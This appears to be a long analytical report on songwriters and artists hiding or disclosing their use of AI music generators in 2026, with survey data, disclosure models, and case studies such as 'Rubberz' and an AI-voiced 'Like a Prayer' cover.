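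SubmitHub, which musicians use to send songs to playlist curators and blogs, ran its detector on more than a million songs released in July 2026. It classed 23.2 percent as entirely AI-generated and another 15.3 percent as containing AI elements that people had modified, as Kielty (2026) reports in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*. Submitters had tagged 31 percent of the AI-generated songs as not AI.

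SubmitHub's 31 percent is much higher than the 6 percent who told Sonarworks they would conceal their use, and it measures what people did rather than what they said they would do. Some of the 31 percent may be detector errors, and some may come from people who wrote every word, generated the rest and sincerely thought of the song as their own. SubmitHub also has an interest in the claim that disclosure is failing, since it launched its detector in response to what it called a "growing disclosure problem". Still, it would take a lot of errors to bring 31 percent down to 6. The main limit is that the people who submitted the songs may not be professionals, let alone hitmakers.

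### How a list experiment would work

Researchers sometimes use a list experiment to study things people don't like to admit, such as racial prejudice or selling a vote. The method lets people report a secret without revealing it to anyone, even the researcher.

A researcher could randomly split songwriters into two groups. The first group gets four harmless statements, such as "I have written a song on a plane" or "I own a twelve-string guitar". Each person says how many are true of them, but not which ones. The second group gets the same four statements and a fifth: "In the past year I used Suno or a similar service on a song that I pitched or released, and I didn't tell my co-writers or the label." They also give only a number, so an answer of "three" doesn't reveal which three statements are true.

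Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the harmless statements should be true of about as many people in each. Any difference between the two averages must therefore come from the fifth statement. Suppose the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4 (these numbers are invented). The difference of 0.3 means the sensitive statement is true of an estimated 30 percent of songwriters.

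This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their answers, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points either way. The true share could plausibly be anything from 18 to 42 percent. If the same 1,000 people all answered a direct question and 30 percent said yes, the margin would be under 3 points, but the answer might be precisely wrong.

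Asking a third group the direct question would help. If the list method put AI use at 30 percent and only 10 percent of the third group admitted to it, the 20-point gap would estimate the share of people who hide their use even in an anonymous survey. None of the surveys of musicians includes such an estimate.

The method doesn't protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" gives them away, so the researcher needs harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. A nervous respondent may also subtract one from the total to be safe. And the fifth statement has to be exact about what the person used and whom they didn't tell, or it will be as vague as asking people whether they "use AI".

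A list experiment also can't fix a bad sample, and there are few hit songwriters to survey. If 200 of them took part, 100 in each group, the margin of error would be about 28 points, so an estimate of 30 percent would be compatible with anything from 2 to 58 percent. Better statements on the list could reduce the margin somewhat, since it is proportional to the standard deviation of the answers. For songwriters in general, the margin would be about 8 points if PRS gave a list like this to as many members as answered its last survey. PRS, ASCAP and BMI also know from their registrations who wrote the songs in the charts, so they could invite those writers by name instead of waiting for them to click on a link.

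## Why do songwriters and producers keep it quiet?

A list experiment could estimate how many songwriters hide their use of AI, but it wouldn't show why they do it. Rolling Stone attributed the secrecy to fear of a backlash. That is probably true for many, but songwriters have other worries besides angry fans, and some don't think there is anything to announce.

### Fans and colleagues

Performers have the most to fear from fans, as Teddy Swims found. By May 2026 listeners liked AI music "less and less", according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Songwriters have less to fear from fans, most of whom couldn't name the person who wrote their favourite song. But they have to worry about the artist, who may turn down a good song if revealing how it was made could cause trouble later.

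Fans don't object to every use of AI. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a single that reached number one in Britain. In surveys about it, 64 percent of British respondents and 58 percent of Americans knew that AI had played a part in its production. That doesn't mean they approved, but the song clearly succeeded anyway.

Songwriters and producers who use AI may find it harder to face their colleagues. Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch 'Say No To Suno' campaign* reports that on February 23, 2026, a month before Rolling Stone's article, seven musicians, executives and advocates published an open letter urging the music community to reject Suno. In the full text, published in The Trichordist's *Say No to Suno*, they compare the company to the thieves who robbed the Louvre. They argue that Suno built its business on musicians' work without permission, and that its output now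 floods streaming services and dilutes the royalties of the people it copied. One of the seven, singer-songwriter Tift Merritt, said musicians' intellectual property "has been consumed in order to replace us", according to WBUR (2026).

The signatories don't condemn all AI, and they call it "wonderful" that many in their community are embracing "responsible AI as a tool for creation". But the Nashville writers were using Suno, so a songwriter who admits to a subscription is admitting to paying the company named in the letter. Seven signatures aren't enough to establish what most songwriters think, though some of the signatories lead organisations that represent musicians. The campaign was still going on June 3, when a plane carried the words "SAY NO TO SUNO" over an investor conference in Santa Monica, according to The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation* (2026).

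Admitting to AI use is also difficult personally, because the track guy and the session players who lose their fees to a $96 subscription may be people the songwriter sees every week.

Other creative workers also worry about how their peers judge their AI use. Anthropic (2025) had its own model, Claude, interview 125 creative professionals, and 70 percent of them mentioned trying to manage those judgments. Nearly half of this sample were writers and only a few were musicians, one of whom said, "I hate to admit it, but the plugin has most of the control". The worry may not be specific to creative work, since 69 percent of 1,000 people from the general workforce mentioned the stigma of using AI at work.

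*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a poll in which 99 percent of visual artists disliked AI and 85 percent refused to use it. It also describes artists caught between companies that want them to work faster with AI and peers who will think less of them if they do. Songwriters whose labels want more hits for less money are in much the same position, and using AI quietly is a way to satisfy both sides.

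### Contracts and lawsuits

Songwriters make a living by owning songs, and nobody can be sure how much of a partly generated song a person can own. The Decoder points out that an AI song without copyright protection would be worthless, and the open letter's signatories warn that most countries largely deny copyright to generated output. A publisher that learns Suno supplied the melody may reasonably ask what rights it is buying.

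This motive is probably strong for writers who generated a tune or a lyric, and weak for those who only generated a demo of a song they had already written. It's also the hardest motive to defend, because it means hiding the use of AI from the person paying for the song.

The lawsuits give songwriters another reason for caution. The three major record companies sued Suno and Udio, not their users, in mid-2024. Still, *Music and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the organisers of the 2024 AI Song Contest, a competition for music made with AI, recommended against using either service because of the litigation. A writer under contract to Universal or Sony, which are still suing Suno, would have even more reason to keep a subscription quiet.

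The lawsuits probably aren't the main reason songwriters and producers keep quiet about using AI. Lauren Christy and several of Charlie Harding's sources in Nashville described their use of it on the record while the cases were going on. If legal worries were the main reason, songwriters should also have become noticeably more open after September 2026, when Suno began replacing the disputed models.

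### Skill, and the view that a tool is just a tool

People admire songwriters and producers for doing something difficult, and admitting to using AI puts that ability in doubt. Queen guarded against a similar doubt long before AI music generators. *Music and Artificial Intelligence* recalls that the band stated in its liner notes that it hadn't used synthesizers, so that listeners would know Brian May had made the sounds on his guitar.

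*I made this (sort of)* (2025) is a first-hand account by a musician and researcher who has worried about authorship and fraudulence since starting to use Suno and Udio in late 2023. To the researcher, claiming to be the author of a track because you wrote the prompt "feels rather weak". The claim seems stronger when people arrange and perform the generated material themselves, as a group of music engineers did with a song called "Funk and Data in Deutschland". By that standard, a Nashville writer who runs a finished song through Suno and then takes it to a studio band has little reason to be embarrassed.

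Some songwriters and producers may see hiding their use of AI as a skill. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who used generative AI at least weekly in fields such as law, IT and the creative industries. Some saw removing every trace of AI from their output as evidence that they were good at their jobs, whereas earlier researchers had explained concealment as shame or a wish for status. A producer who replays a generated riff so well that nobody suspects its origin could easily feel the same way. The sample is tiny and nobody was chosen for being a musician, so the study can suggest this motive but can't show how common it is in studios.

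Others feel no need to hide their use of AI but see no reason to announce it. *Dream machine* presents their argument that software already corrects singers' pitch and moves drum hits onto a perfect grid, and that a generator is the next step in the same direction. The rapper Tyga has compared AI to Auto-Tune. Saving Country Music replied that Suno, unlike Auto-Tune, doesn't need a human singer.

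Which of them is right depends on the use. Saving Country Music reports that Joe Nichols told an interviewer he puts songs he has written into Suno to hear whether they come out as gospel or bluegrass, and goes no further. That is fairly close to playing a song to a friend. A generated soul sample with an invented singer is much harder to compare to pitch correction.

The argument that AI is just another tool explains only some of the silence. Producers don't usually announce which compressor they used, but they'll tell anyone who asks. A songwriter who changes the subject when a co-writer asks about Suno must have another motive.

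### What an admission costs

The best-known research on this question is "The transparency dilemma" (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, in which participants judged someone who did or didn't disclose using AI for a task. Disclosure lowered trust every time. The university's own account, by Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three examples:

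| Who judged | What the other party disclosed | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A professor used AI for grading | 16% |
| Investors | A firm used AI in its ads | 18% |
| Clients | A graphic designer used AI | 20% |

The University of Arizona paper *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) found that trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. It fell furthest when somebody else revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector. A positive view of technology only slightly reduced the loss of trust.

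In a later experiment in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and showed them a letter in which the managing director fired a colleague. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in him was 2.38 among those who saw he had used ChatGPT, about 15 percent lower than the 2.81 among the others.

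The people who knew about ChatGPT also rated the director's methods as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think that people first see the methods as unusual and then judge the director more harshly as a result. They measured these impressions but didn't manipulate them separately, so the order is a theory. If it's right, the penalty for songwriters should shrink as AI becomes ordinary in studios.

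It's risky to apply these percentages to pop music. The researchers say they studied first encounters with strangers and a narrow set of office tasks, and that creative work remains untested. Fans have often followed a singer for years, and that loyalty might make them more forgiving or make the discovery feel like a betrayal. The percentages also measure trust rather than sales. People who trust a singer 20 percent less won't necessarily play the song 20 percent less, because they can enjoy a chorus without relying on the singer.

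On the other hand, pop sells authenticity more openly than a warehouse does. The closest match in the experiments is probably the graphic designer, who, like a songwriter, sells creative work to a client. The experiments are therefore a better guide to what a publisher or an artist might think than to what the public will do. But participants' lower opinion of an imaginary designer doesn't show whether a star would turn down a song she loves.

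### When silence pays

A songwriter who thinks only about the consequences can treat the decision as a bet. Suppose disclosing would cost 10 and being found out would cost 40, in thousands of dollars or any other unit (both numbers are invented). Silence costs nothing unless someone exposes it, so its expected cost is the chance of exposure multiplied by 40. Silence pays as long as

chance of exposure × 40 < 10,

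which means as long as the chance is below 25 percent. In general, the break-even chance is the loss from disclosing divided by the loss from exposure. Schilke and Reimann's finding that exposure is worse than confession matters here because, if the two cost the same, silence would always be the better bet.

The chance of exposure varies widely with how the generator is used. If musicians re-record a generated demo, only the people who were in the room can reveal its origin, and a songwriter who worked alone has no witnesses. A generated vocal on a released track is much riskier, because anyone can run a detector on it.

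The risk also adds up over a career. If each secretly generated song has a 3 percent chance of exposure, one song is a safe bet. After ten songs, the chance that at least one has come out is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent, which is just over the break-even point. (This assumes that the risks are independent and that the songwriter pays the 10 or the 40 only once.)

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a fuller model for creators on platforms like YouTube. Viewers value work labelled as AI at a fraction *f* of what they would otherwise think it was worth. If the platform catches a creator who hid the AI, they multiply that value by a second fraction, *k*, for the breach of trust. Without any further penalty from the platform, hiding beats disclosing when the chance of detection is below

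(1 − *f*) / (1 − *fk*).

This is the same rule: the loss from disclosing divided by the loss from exposure. If *f* is 0.9 and *k* is two-thirds, the loss is 10 percent from disclosing and 40 percent from exposure, so the answer is again 25 percent.

In the model, creators can also choose not to use AI. When AI is useful but not overwhelmingly so, they can split into three groups. Those with the most hostile audiences don't use it, those with the most tolerant audiences use it and say so, and those in between use it and hide it. But Wu and colleagues assume that the platform identifies AI correctly more than half the time. For a re-recorded demo, the chance of detection is close to zero, so even a traditional country writer with a hostile audience does best by using AI and hiding it.

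Songwriters also have a reason to wait that neither calculation includes. They can't take back a disclosure, so if the penalty is likely to fade, they may do better to stay quiet now and disclose in a few years.

### Why silence doesn't unravel

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that this kind of silence shouldn't last. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, the best sellers will do so, buyers will think less of everyone who stays silent, and the next-best sellers will then have to prove theirs too.

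Suppose four songwriters did 100, 70, 40 and 10 percent of the work on their songs, and publishers pay more for human work. If all four keep quiet, publishers assume the average, 55 percent. The first writer did more than that, so she proves she did everything herself. The average for the other three drops to 40 percent, which gives the second writer a reason to prove his 70. Now the average for the remaining two is 25, so the third comes forward as well. Only the writer who did 10 percent is still silent, so publishers can infer that writer's share.

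Any musician can claim to have used no AI, but the claim is very hard to prove. A songwriter can produce a notebook full of lyrics, but she could have copied them from a chatbot. *Detecting Musical Deepfakes* (2025) describes a band that listeners accused of being entirely AI-generated, partly because it played no live shows and had AI artwork on its albums. The band released videos of how it made its music. Few acts would film their work before anyone had accused them, and a video of one session can't rule out the use of a generator in another.

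Academics have the same problem. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), editors and reviewers said they largely rely on authors to report their own AI use, and one participant complained that "there is no proof in any sense".

A partial admission can make things worse. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) warns that someone could disclose a minor edit to an image, hide the fact that AI generated the whole picture, and gain credibility for being open. Similarly, a producer could admit to using AI for noise removal but not disclose that it generated the chorus.

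The second problem is that audiences don't assume the worst. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, such as a job application or a thank-you note. Everyone in a given scenario read the same text, and the researchers varied only what they were told about its origin. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, skill and creativity. The averages, on a standardised scale, were:

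| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI judged Alex as favourably as those who knew he had written every word, even though 46 percent of the participants had used a chatbot for their own messages in the previous two weeks. When the researchers raised the possibility of AI, ratings fell, but only as much as if people thought there was about a 19 percent chance that AI had written the email.

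So a songwriter who did all her own work has little to gain from proving it, because people already assume she did. She might even be worse off for raising the subject, as Alex was when participants merely learned that AI use was possible. And if she never comes forward, nobody thinks less of the writers who keep quiet.

The experiment dates from late 2024 and concerns emails. Listeners have since heard a lot about AI music and may well be more suspicious now. If so, writers would gain less by staying silent, but for secrecy to unravel, honest writers would still need some way to prove their claim.

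People who did use AI also have little reason to be the first to say so. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) makes this point about scientists, arguing that disclosure harms the person who discloses but benefits the whole profession. Only 1.5 percent of medical manuscripts disclose help from a language model.

### What songwriters believe about each other

Silence can also reinforce itself. A songwriter who uses Suno and privately thinks it's fine might see colleagues share the open letter, never hear any of them mention a subscription, and conclude that they disapprove. So she says nothing, and her silence helps convince the next songwriter of the same thing. In principle, most of a profession could use a tool while nearly everyone in it believed the others would condemn them.

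Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In the classic example, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller surveyed Princeton students about campus drinking in 1993. According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), students were less comfortable with the drinking than they believed other students were. Those who felt their views differed from other students' were also less likely to act on them.

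Zhu and Molnar found a similar misjudgement about AI. Their participants guessed that 42 percent of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message, but a larger share of the participants had done so themselves in the past two weeks. For their own friends, relatives and close colleagues, they guessed only 34 percent. People who take online surveys may use AI more than most, which would explain some of the gap between the participants' own use and their guess for Americans, but not why they thought it was rarer among the people they knew best.

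People sometimes estimate their peers' AI use accurately. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at a liberal arts college guessed that 64.5 percent of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62 percent reported using it at least occasionally. Groups that used AI more also gave higher estimates, perhaps because students judge by the people around them. Songwriters who spend every day in co-writing sessions may likewise have a good idea of how common Suno is, while those who write alone hear only rumours.

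Songwriters may know how many of their colleagues use AI without knowing what those colleagues think of it. But much of the disapproval is sincere. Most of Tracklib's followers opposed generating full songs, and they said so in a survey, not in front of friends. Pluralistic ignorance, where people misjudge what others think, can therefore explain only part of the silence. A survey could measure how much by asking songwriters what they think of a colleague who uses Suno for demos, and then how they expect most other songwriters to answer. If their guesses were much harsher than the real opinions, publishing the results might make it easier to speak up.

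## What happened to artists who admitted AI use or were accused of it?

Between late 2025 and autumn 2026, some artists admitted using AI, and other people exposed a few who hadn't. Most of them drew criticism, often from fellow musicians, but it's hard to find one who lost an audience. The two songs with the best figures, Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" and Josh Fawaz's cover of "Like a Prayer", stayed popular after both men acknowledged using AI.

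### Two voluntary admissions

Teddy Swims, the American singer of "Lose Control", talked about AI on stage at the SXSW Sydney festival in 2025. According to MusicRadar's *Teddy Swims admits he’s used AI on his own material*, his producers had used it to change one word in a lyric, which saved him from going to the studio and "doing the line 15 times". He also uploaded acoustic versions of new songs to hear them as country or rock. He was less keen on wholly artificial singers, but he liked the chorus in one AI video of himself and asked its creator whether he could rework it. He learned that he would need permission to use a song that imitated his own voice, which he said "just sounds like bullshit".

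The Decoder later wrote that Teddy Swims drew heavy criticism. Any effect on his sales is hard to trace, partly because reports of his talk don't identify the song with the altered word, so people who objected had no particular record to avoid. Alston (2025), in *Teddy Swims Says He Uses AI to Make Music*, notes that "Lose Control" had recently passed 10 million units in the United States. Most of those sales and streams must have come before he said anything about AI, so they don't show whether the admission harmed him.

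Joe Nichols, who tries out some of his own songs in Suno, told the website Taste of Country that other writers had used it on a song he recorded. Brett Warren, Jason Sellers and Lance Miller wrote "Say La V" more or less as a joke, and used Suno only to make the demo they pitched. Nichols sent it back, saying "Too pop!", but he kept humming the tune and eventually recorded a more country version, which came out on July 17, 2026. Listeners would probably never have known about the demo without that interview.

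In the same interview, Nichols accused other singers of "lying through their teeth" when they say they don't use Suno. He named no one, and he acknowledged that some of them define AI narrowly or don't know how their songs were made. He had also just admitted using AI himself, so it would suit him if everyone else used it too.

Saving Country Music doesn't give sales figures for "Say La V", but many of its readers commented on the song. One appreciated the artist's candour but promised never to listen to it or any of his new songs again. Another thought it sounded like AI but wouldn't write off all his music. A third compared a Suno demo to one made with MIDI backing tracks, which nobody expects liner notes to mention. The site is openly hostile to AI music, so its readers are probably harsher than the average country radio listener.

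### "Rubberz" and two months of denial

Rolling Stone's March report did not name a hit in which an established artist had hidden AI-generated material, but "Rubberz" provided an example that summer. Fenix Flexin, a founding member of the Los Angeles rap group Shoreline Mafia, released the synth-pop song on June 5. Purps on the Beat produced it, and Fenix Flexin appears to sing on it in a British accent.

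Listeners suspected that Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" was AI-generated as soon as he posted snippets. An interviewer asked him about it before the full release, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song “Rubberz” Is AI-Generated*. He and Purps on the Beat denied using AI. XXL's *Fenix Flexin’s Viral Song ‘Rubberz’ Has People Convinced It’s AI* gives his reply as "No Sir" and quotes a fan who wanted a "REAL live performance" as proof.

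In late July the producer Medasin published a detailed case against Fenix Flexin. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) describes the evidence. Medasin easily reproduced the voice with Treblo, an AI music generator, and showed that the software kept returning lyrical ideas from "Rubberz". He also noticed that one snippet's filename contained "Sonauto", Treblo's old name.

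Fenix responded by posting the song's stems, the separate parts that a producer who built a track would normally have. Medasin replied with a second video showing that anyone can use software to split a finished track into stems. He also said Fenix had layered his own voice over the AI-generated one to make it look real. Fenix deleted his video.

On August 3 Treblo released a tool for recognising its own output, and when Stereogum uploaded "Rubberz" the tool returned "Very likely Treblo". The company's co-founder, Ryan Tremblay, said someone appeared to have used its model "to find a sound that millions of people connected with". Tremblay had a reason to claim the song, because a hit is good advertising for a company with four employees. But the filename, which didn't come from Treblo, was already strong evidence.

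Fenix admitted within days that AI had been used. He told a fan on Instagram that he had never denied using it and had only said it had "nun to do with the recording process", as Catlin (2026) reports in *One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With AI*. He was still denying that AI was involved in the recording, but if Medasin is right, Treblo supplied most of it. Fenix also wrote that he hadn't known what the app was until the song was being mixed and people began to comment, which would mean that somebody else had used it.

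The song had reached No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, while Fenix was still denying AI use. Stereogum calls it the first AI-generated hit to reach the Hot 100. Its popularity doesn't seem to have collapsed after the admission. T1Trend's *Song Analytics*, an automated chart tracker, listed it at No. 35 on Apple Music's American chart, up ten places in a week, after 109 days in the top 100. If those days are counted from the release date, the listing dates from about September 21, more than six weeks after the admission. The tracker is a weak source, but it would have to be badly wrong for the song to have flopped.

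Critics were less forgiving, though many had disliked the song from the start. Gazetteer SF's *How San Francisco gave ‘Rubberz’ its bounce* called it the "slop song of the summer". The label, Empire, kept quiet. Its chief executive, Ghazi Shami, had said in January that anyone in the music business who doesn't use AI will be at "a severe competitive disadvantage", so he was unlikely to punish an artist for using it. Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* even said that the new album by Future, a much bigger rap star, included an imitation of "Rubberz".

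### Tyga's guitar solos

Tyga's *$tarface*, ten tracks in the style of 1980s pop, came out on July 31, also through Empire. He had recently made a song with Fenix, and people began to wonder about his synthesizers too. When Vibe magazine asked whether he had used AI music programs, he confirmed that he had (Galiher, 2026, *Tyga Says He Used AI in the Making of His New ‘$tarface’*). He said he had never talked about it because a magician doesn't explain his tricks, and that he had written the songs and performed all the vocals himself.

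A week later, Tyga told TMZ that AI had produced the synths and some of the guitar solos, according to 99JAMZ's *Tyga clarifies AI use on '$tarface' album* (2026). This didn't contradict what he'd told Vibe, but it made clear that AI had generated parts of the music. On another record, a guitarist would have been paid to perform those solos.

The rapper and singer Doja Cat said on a livestream that Tyga was "a penis for making an AI album". Tyga replied that she had made a "demonic" album and that he loved her anyway. No sales or streaming figures show whether listeners agreed with her.

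### A cover of "Like a Prayer"

Josh Fawaz, an Australian DJ and producer, released his version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" on April 14, 2026. It has a new female vocal, and at first the credits named no singer. Another producer, Mitch Thomas, posted a video alleging that Fawaz's music "is generated entirely with AI". Fawaz told him to "stop having a little sook" (a sulk) and said he uses "AI as a tool", but didn't say whether he had used it on this song.

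The Music Network reports that Josh Fawaz added AI credits in July after a Spotify executive urged artists to declare their use of AI. According to Jenke (2026), in *Josh Fawaz Adds AI Credit To Madonna Rework Following Backlash*, the credits list generative AI for the vocals, both generative AI and Josh Fawaz for the drums, and another person, Fadi Fawaz, for the synthesizer. This confirms that the vocals were AI-generated but doesn't prove Thomas's claim that the track was "entirely" AI-generated. The new credits appeared only on the album version. The single, which is the same recording, still had no mention of AI.

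Australian musicians condemned Fawaz, but commercial radio played the song heavily. It topped the national airplay chart for four weeks, according to *AI Madonna rework was #1 on Australian radio charts* (Waworuntu, 2026). During one working week in July, it made up 36 percent of KIIS Sydney's daytime plays of Australian music. Australian stations have local content requirements to meet, and a Madonna song by an Australian DJ is presumably a convenient way to meet them. Mixmag describes a Sea FM presenter who shared a video of herself enjoying the track, with a caption asking whether anyone could confirm that the vocals were AI.

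The song had more than 38 million Spotify streams by mid-July and 48 million by late August, according to Novara Media's *AI-Generated Songs Banned From Music Charts in Australia*. It averaged about 400,000 streams a day in the three months before the credit and 250,000 a day in the six weeks after it. But the song had already peaked on the radio in June, and most hits fade by then anyway. Many listeners also never saw the credit, because it was missing from the single. A boycott would probably have caused a steeper fall, though a small loss is possible.

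The only significant penalty came from the industry. Starting with its chart of August 31, ARIA (2026), the Australian record companies' trade body, barred wholly AI-generated tracks. Its rules require that humans "performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments" (Fortune, 2026), and the cover appears to fail that requirement, judging by its own credits. By the time the rules applied, the cover had spent 16 weeks in the top 20 of the Australian singles chart, which covers only local acts, and was still at No. 4. On the main singles chart, it had got no higher than No. 67 by mid-July.

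### Denials

Fans accused the country star Luke Bryan of using AI on his single "Fish Hunt Golf Drink". Unlike Medasin, they produced no filename or matching output. Bryan called the accusation "completely false" at a golf event in June, according to Wide Open Country's *Luke Bryan Addresses Backlash that His New Song Are AI-Generated*. Chase McGill and Matt Dragstrem, who wrote the song without Bryan, told Rolling Stone that they didn't use AI. McGill said he has only ever succeeded in country music by "sitting in the room with good friends" and making up a song, according to KX 94.7.

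Bryan was still being asked about AI in September, and by then he answered more carefully. In a radio interview quoted in *Luke Bryan Denies "Frustrating" Allegation That He Uses AI to Write Songs* (Gawley, 2026), he said outside writers now pitch him demos sung in an AI copy of his voice. He added that his new album has songs by people he barely knows, and that he could vouch only for the ones he wrote himself. Read strictly, his assurance doesn't cover "Fish Hunt Golf Drink", so the public has to rely on McGill and Dragstrem for that song.

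Bryan's caution makes him more believable. It also confirms, from a star's perspective, what Charlie Harding's sources said about demos in imitation voices, and shows that a singer can be honest and still not know how a song began. Bryan was frustrated that a "17-year-old kid" could make an accusation and an artist would then have to explain himself. Whether he lost any listeners because of the rumour isn't documented.

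Prince's estate faced a similar rumour about "Calabama", a song on *Timeless*, the collection it released on August 28. Galiher (2026) reports in *Prince’s Estate Responds to Rumors That AI Was Used* that the estate named three horn players, Greg Boyer, Adrian Crutchfield and Lynn Grissett, who had overdubbed the line Prince sketched on a synthesizer. The album's packaging also credited them. Naming the players is a much better defence than providing stems, because reporters can contact them. The estate acknowledged that some fans might object to anyone finishing the song, even with musicians Prince had picked himself.

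The Hard Times, a satirical site, published a fake denial by Morgan Wallen, another country star, in which he reads out the prompt along with the chatbot's answer.

### Did the backlash do any damage?

Artists who fear criticism for using AI are right to expect it, but its severity had little to do with how much of the work AI had done. Swims drew heavy criticism for using AI to change a word and restyle some demos, while Australian radio kept playing a record whose lead singer didn't exist. Jenke (2026) argues in *The Creation Of AI-Generated Music Isn't The Biggest Problem* that the public doesn't seem to care, and the airplay supports him in the case of this one song.

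Commercial harm is harder to find, but the evidence comes from two unusual songs. An argument over whether a voice is real attracts curious listeners, and when someone plays "Rubberz" to judge the accent, that play counts as much toward its chart position as a fan's. The song might have done better or worse without the controversy.

These outcomes are also weak evidence of what would happen to a professional who writes songs for other people. Fenix needs listeners, whereas a Nashville songwriter needs publishers to open emails and colleagues to book sessions. If those publishers and colleagues stopped, the change wouldn't appear in the charts, and the songwriter probably wouldn't announce it.

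Fenix's denial made things worse for him in one respect, because it kept the story going. Medasin said he wished the rapper would "come clean", and the stems Fenix posted in his own defence led directly to the second video. Tyga is a fairly good comparison because he had the same label and a similar sound, and he confirmed his AI use when asked in the same week. The documented fallout for him was an insult and a follow-up interview.

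Denial may have helped commercially, though. "Rubberz" entered the Hot 100 while Fenix was still insisting that it was real, and nobody knows how it would have done with an AI credit from the start. Schilke and Reimann's participants trusted people least when somebody else exposed their AI use, but Fenix's listeners could think he was lying and still play the song. If other performers face as few consequences, silence is a better choice for them than those experiments suggest.

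Critics did care about the lying. Stereogum mentions in passing that Luke Steele of Empire of the Sun says he uses AI, and that Charli XCX's "No One Lasts Forever" involved an AI sampling plugin, which her producers had openly discussed. It treats generating a whole song and lying about it as a different matter. An artist who admits early to limited use may be treated like Steele, but Fenix had given up that chance by August.

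### Did reactions soften during 2026?

Artists seem to have become more willing to admit using AI, but the evidence is weak. Ratings Game Music's *Fenix Flexin Admits AI Helped Create Viral Hit “RUBBERZ” After Earlier Denials*, a short blog post, concludes from the two August admissions that people are "increasingly comfortable" with doing so. But Fenix admitted it after being caught and Tyga after being asked, and the two had worked together, so they are a poor sample of the music business. Defector's critic argued more cautiously that such admissions help to normalise AI in music.

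There is less sign that audiences softened. In May, Michigan Public reported data from the research company Luminate showing that people were least comfortable with AI music that mimics existing artists. A few weeks later, "Rubberz", which Stereogum describes as a pastiche with "faux-Morrissey vocals", spread widely on social media. People who dislike the idea in a survey may still enjoy a particular song, or the song's fans and its objectors may be different people.

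Around the start of September, the singer Mary J. Blige appeared in an advertisement for Suno, in which she seemed to be discovering the software in a studio. Stereogum's *Suno Pulls Reviled Mary J. Blige Ad, Claims They Were Misled* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the ad after a bad online reaction and claimed it had been misled about her approval. Promoting an AI company is different from using its product, and people who don't mind a generated guitar solo may still resent a star who seems to be advertising the generator. Even so, a songwriter who saw the backlash would hardly have concluded that it was now safe to admit using AI.

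### The cases nobody can see

Every artist in this section either talked about using AI, left traces of it, or became famous enough for strangers to investigate. Fenix, a Los Angeles rapper, hid it badly. He suddenly had a British accent, and he posted a snippet with the generator's name in the file name. A careful producer would rename the file and choose a more plausible voice, or have a singer re-record the part.

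The sample therefore leaves out writers who successfully hid their AI use and so faced no backlash. The voluntary admissions are skewed as well. Swims and Nichols could choose what to reveal, and both described modest uses. Writers with more to lose, or more AI use to admit, had better reasons to stay quiet, so the mild consequences for those who spoke up probably understate how much an admission would harm the rest.

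The missing cases are also likely to be the kind Rolling Stone's sources described, in which a songwriter generates a demo and a band re-records it. "Say La V" is the only released song listed here with that history, and it is included because Nichols chose to disclose it.

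## Can listeners tell, and how do they react when they are told?

Listeners suspected AI in "Rubberz" as soon as they heard the snippets, but in tests most people do poorly at telling AI-generated songs from human ones. People often like a piece of music less when researchers tell them AI made it, although the effect varies with the genre and some experiments don't find it. In surveys, most people want AI music labeled. Almost all of this evidence concerns tracks that AI made from start to finish, so it's a weaker guide to how people would react to a song with one generated part.

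### The 97 percent test

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos, working for Deezer, played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked them which were fully AI-generated. Ninety-seven percent failed. Wendel, announcing the result for Deezer, concluded that 97 percent of people can't tell the difference.

O'Brien points out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that people had to judge all three tracks correctly to pass, so anyone who got two right still failed.

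Even so, a 3 percent pass rate is strangely low. Someone guessing at random would get all three tracks right 12.5 percent of the time (½ × ½ × ½). Among 9,000 listeners, that would be about 1,125 passes, but only about 270 people passed.

Deezer's announcement doesn't list the answer options. If "don't know" was one of them and people picked among three answers at random, 1 in 27 would have passed, or 3.7 percent, which is close to the real result. But two answers are enough to explain it if people were reluctant to call a track AI. Two of the three tracks were AI-generated. Suppose people hear no difference and call any track AI with probability *q*. Their chance of getting all three right is

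*q* × *q* × (1 − *q*).

If *q* is one half, the chance of judging all three tracks correctly is again 12.5 percent. If listeners call only one track in five AI, that chance drops to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2 percent. They would still judge 40 percent of the individual tracks correctly, because they'd be right about the human track 80 percent of the time and about each AI track 20 percent of the time.

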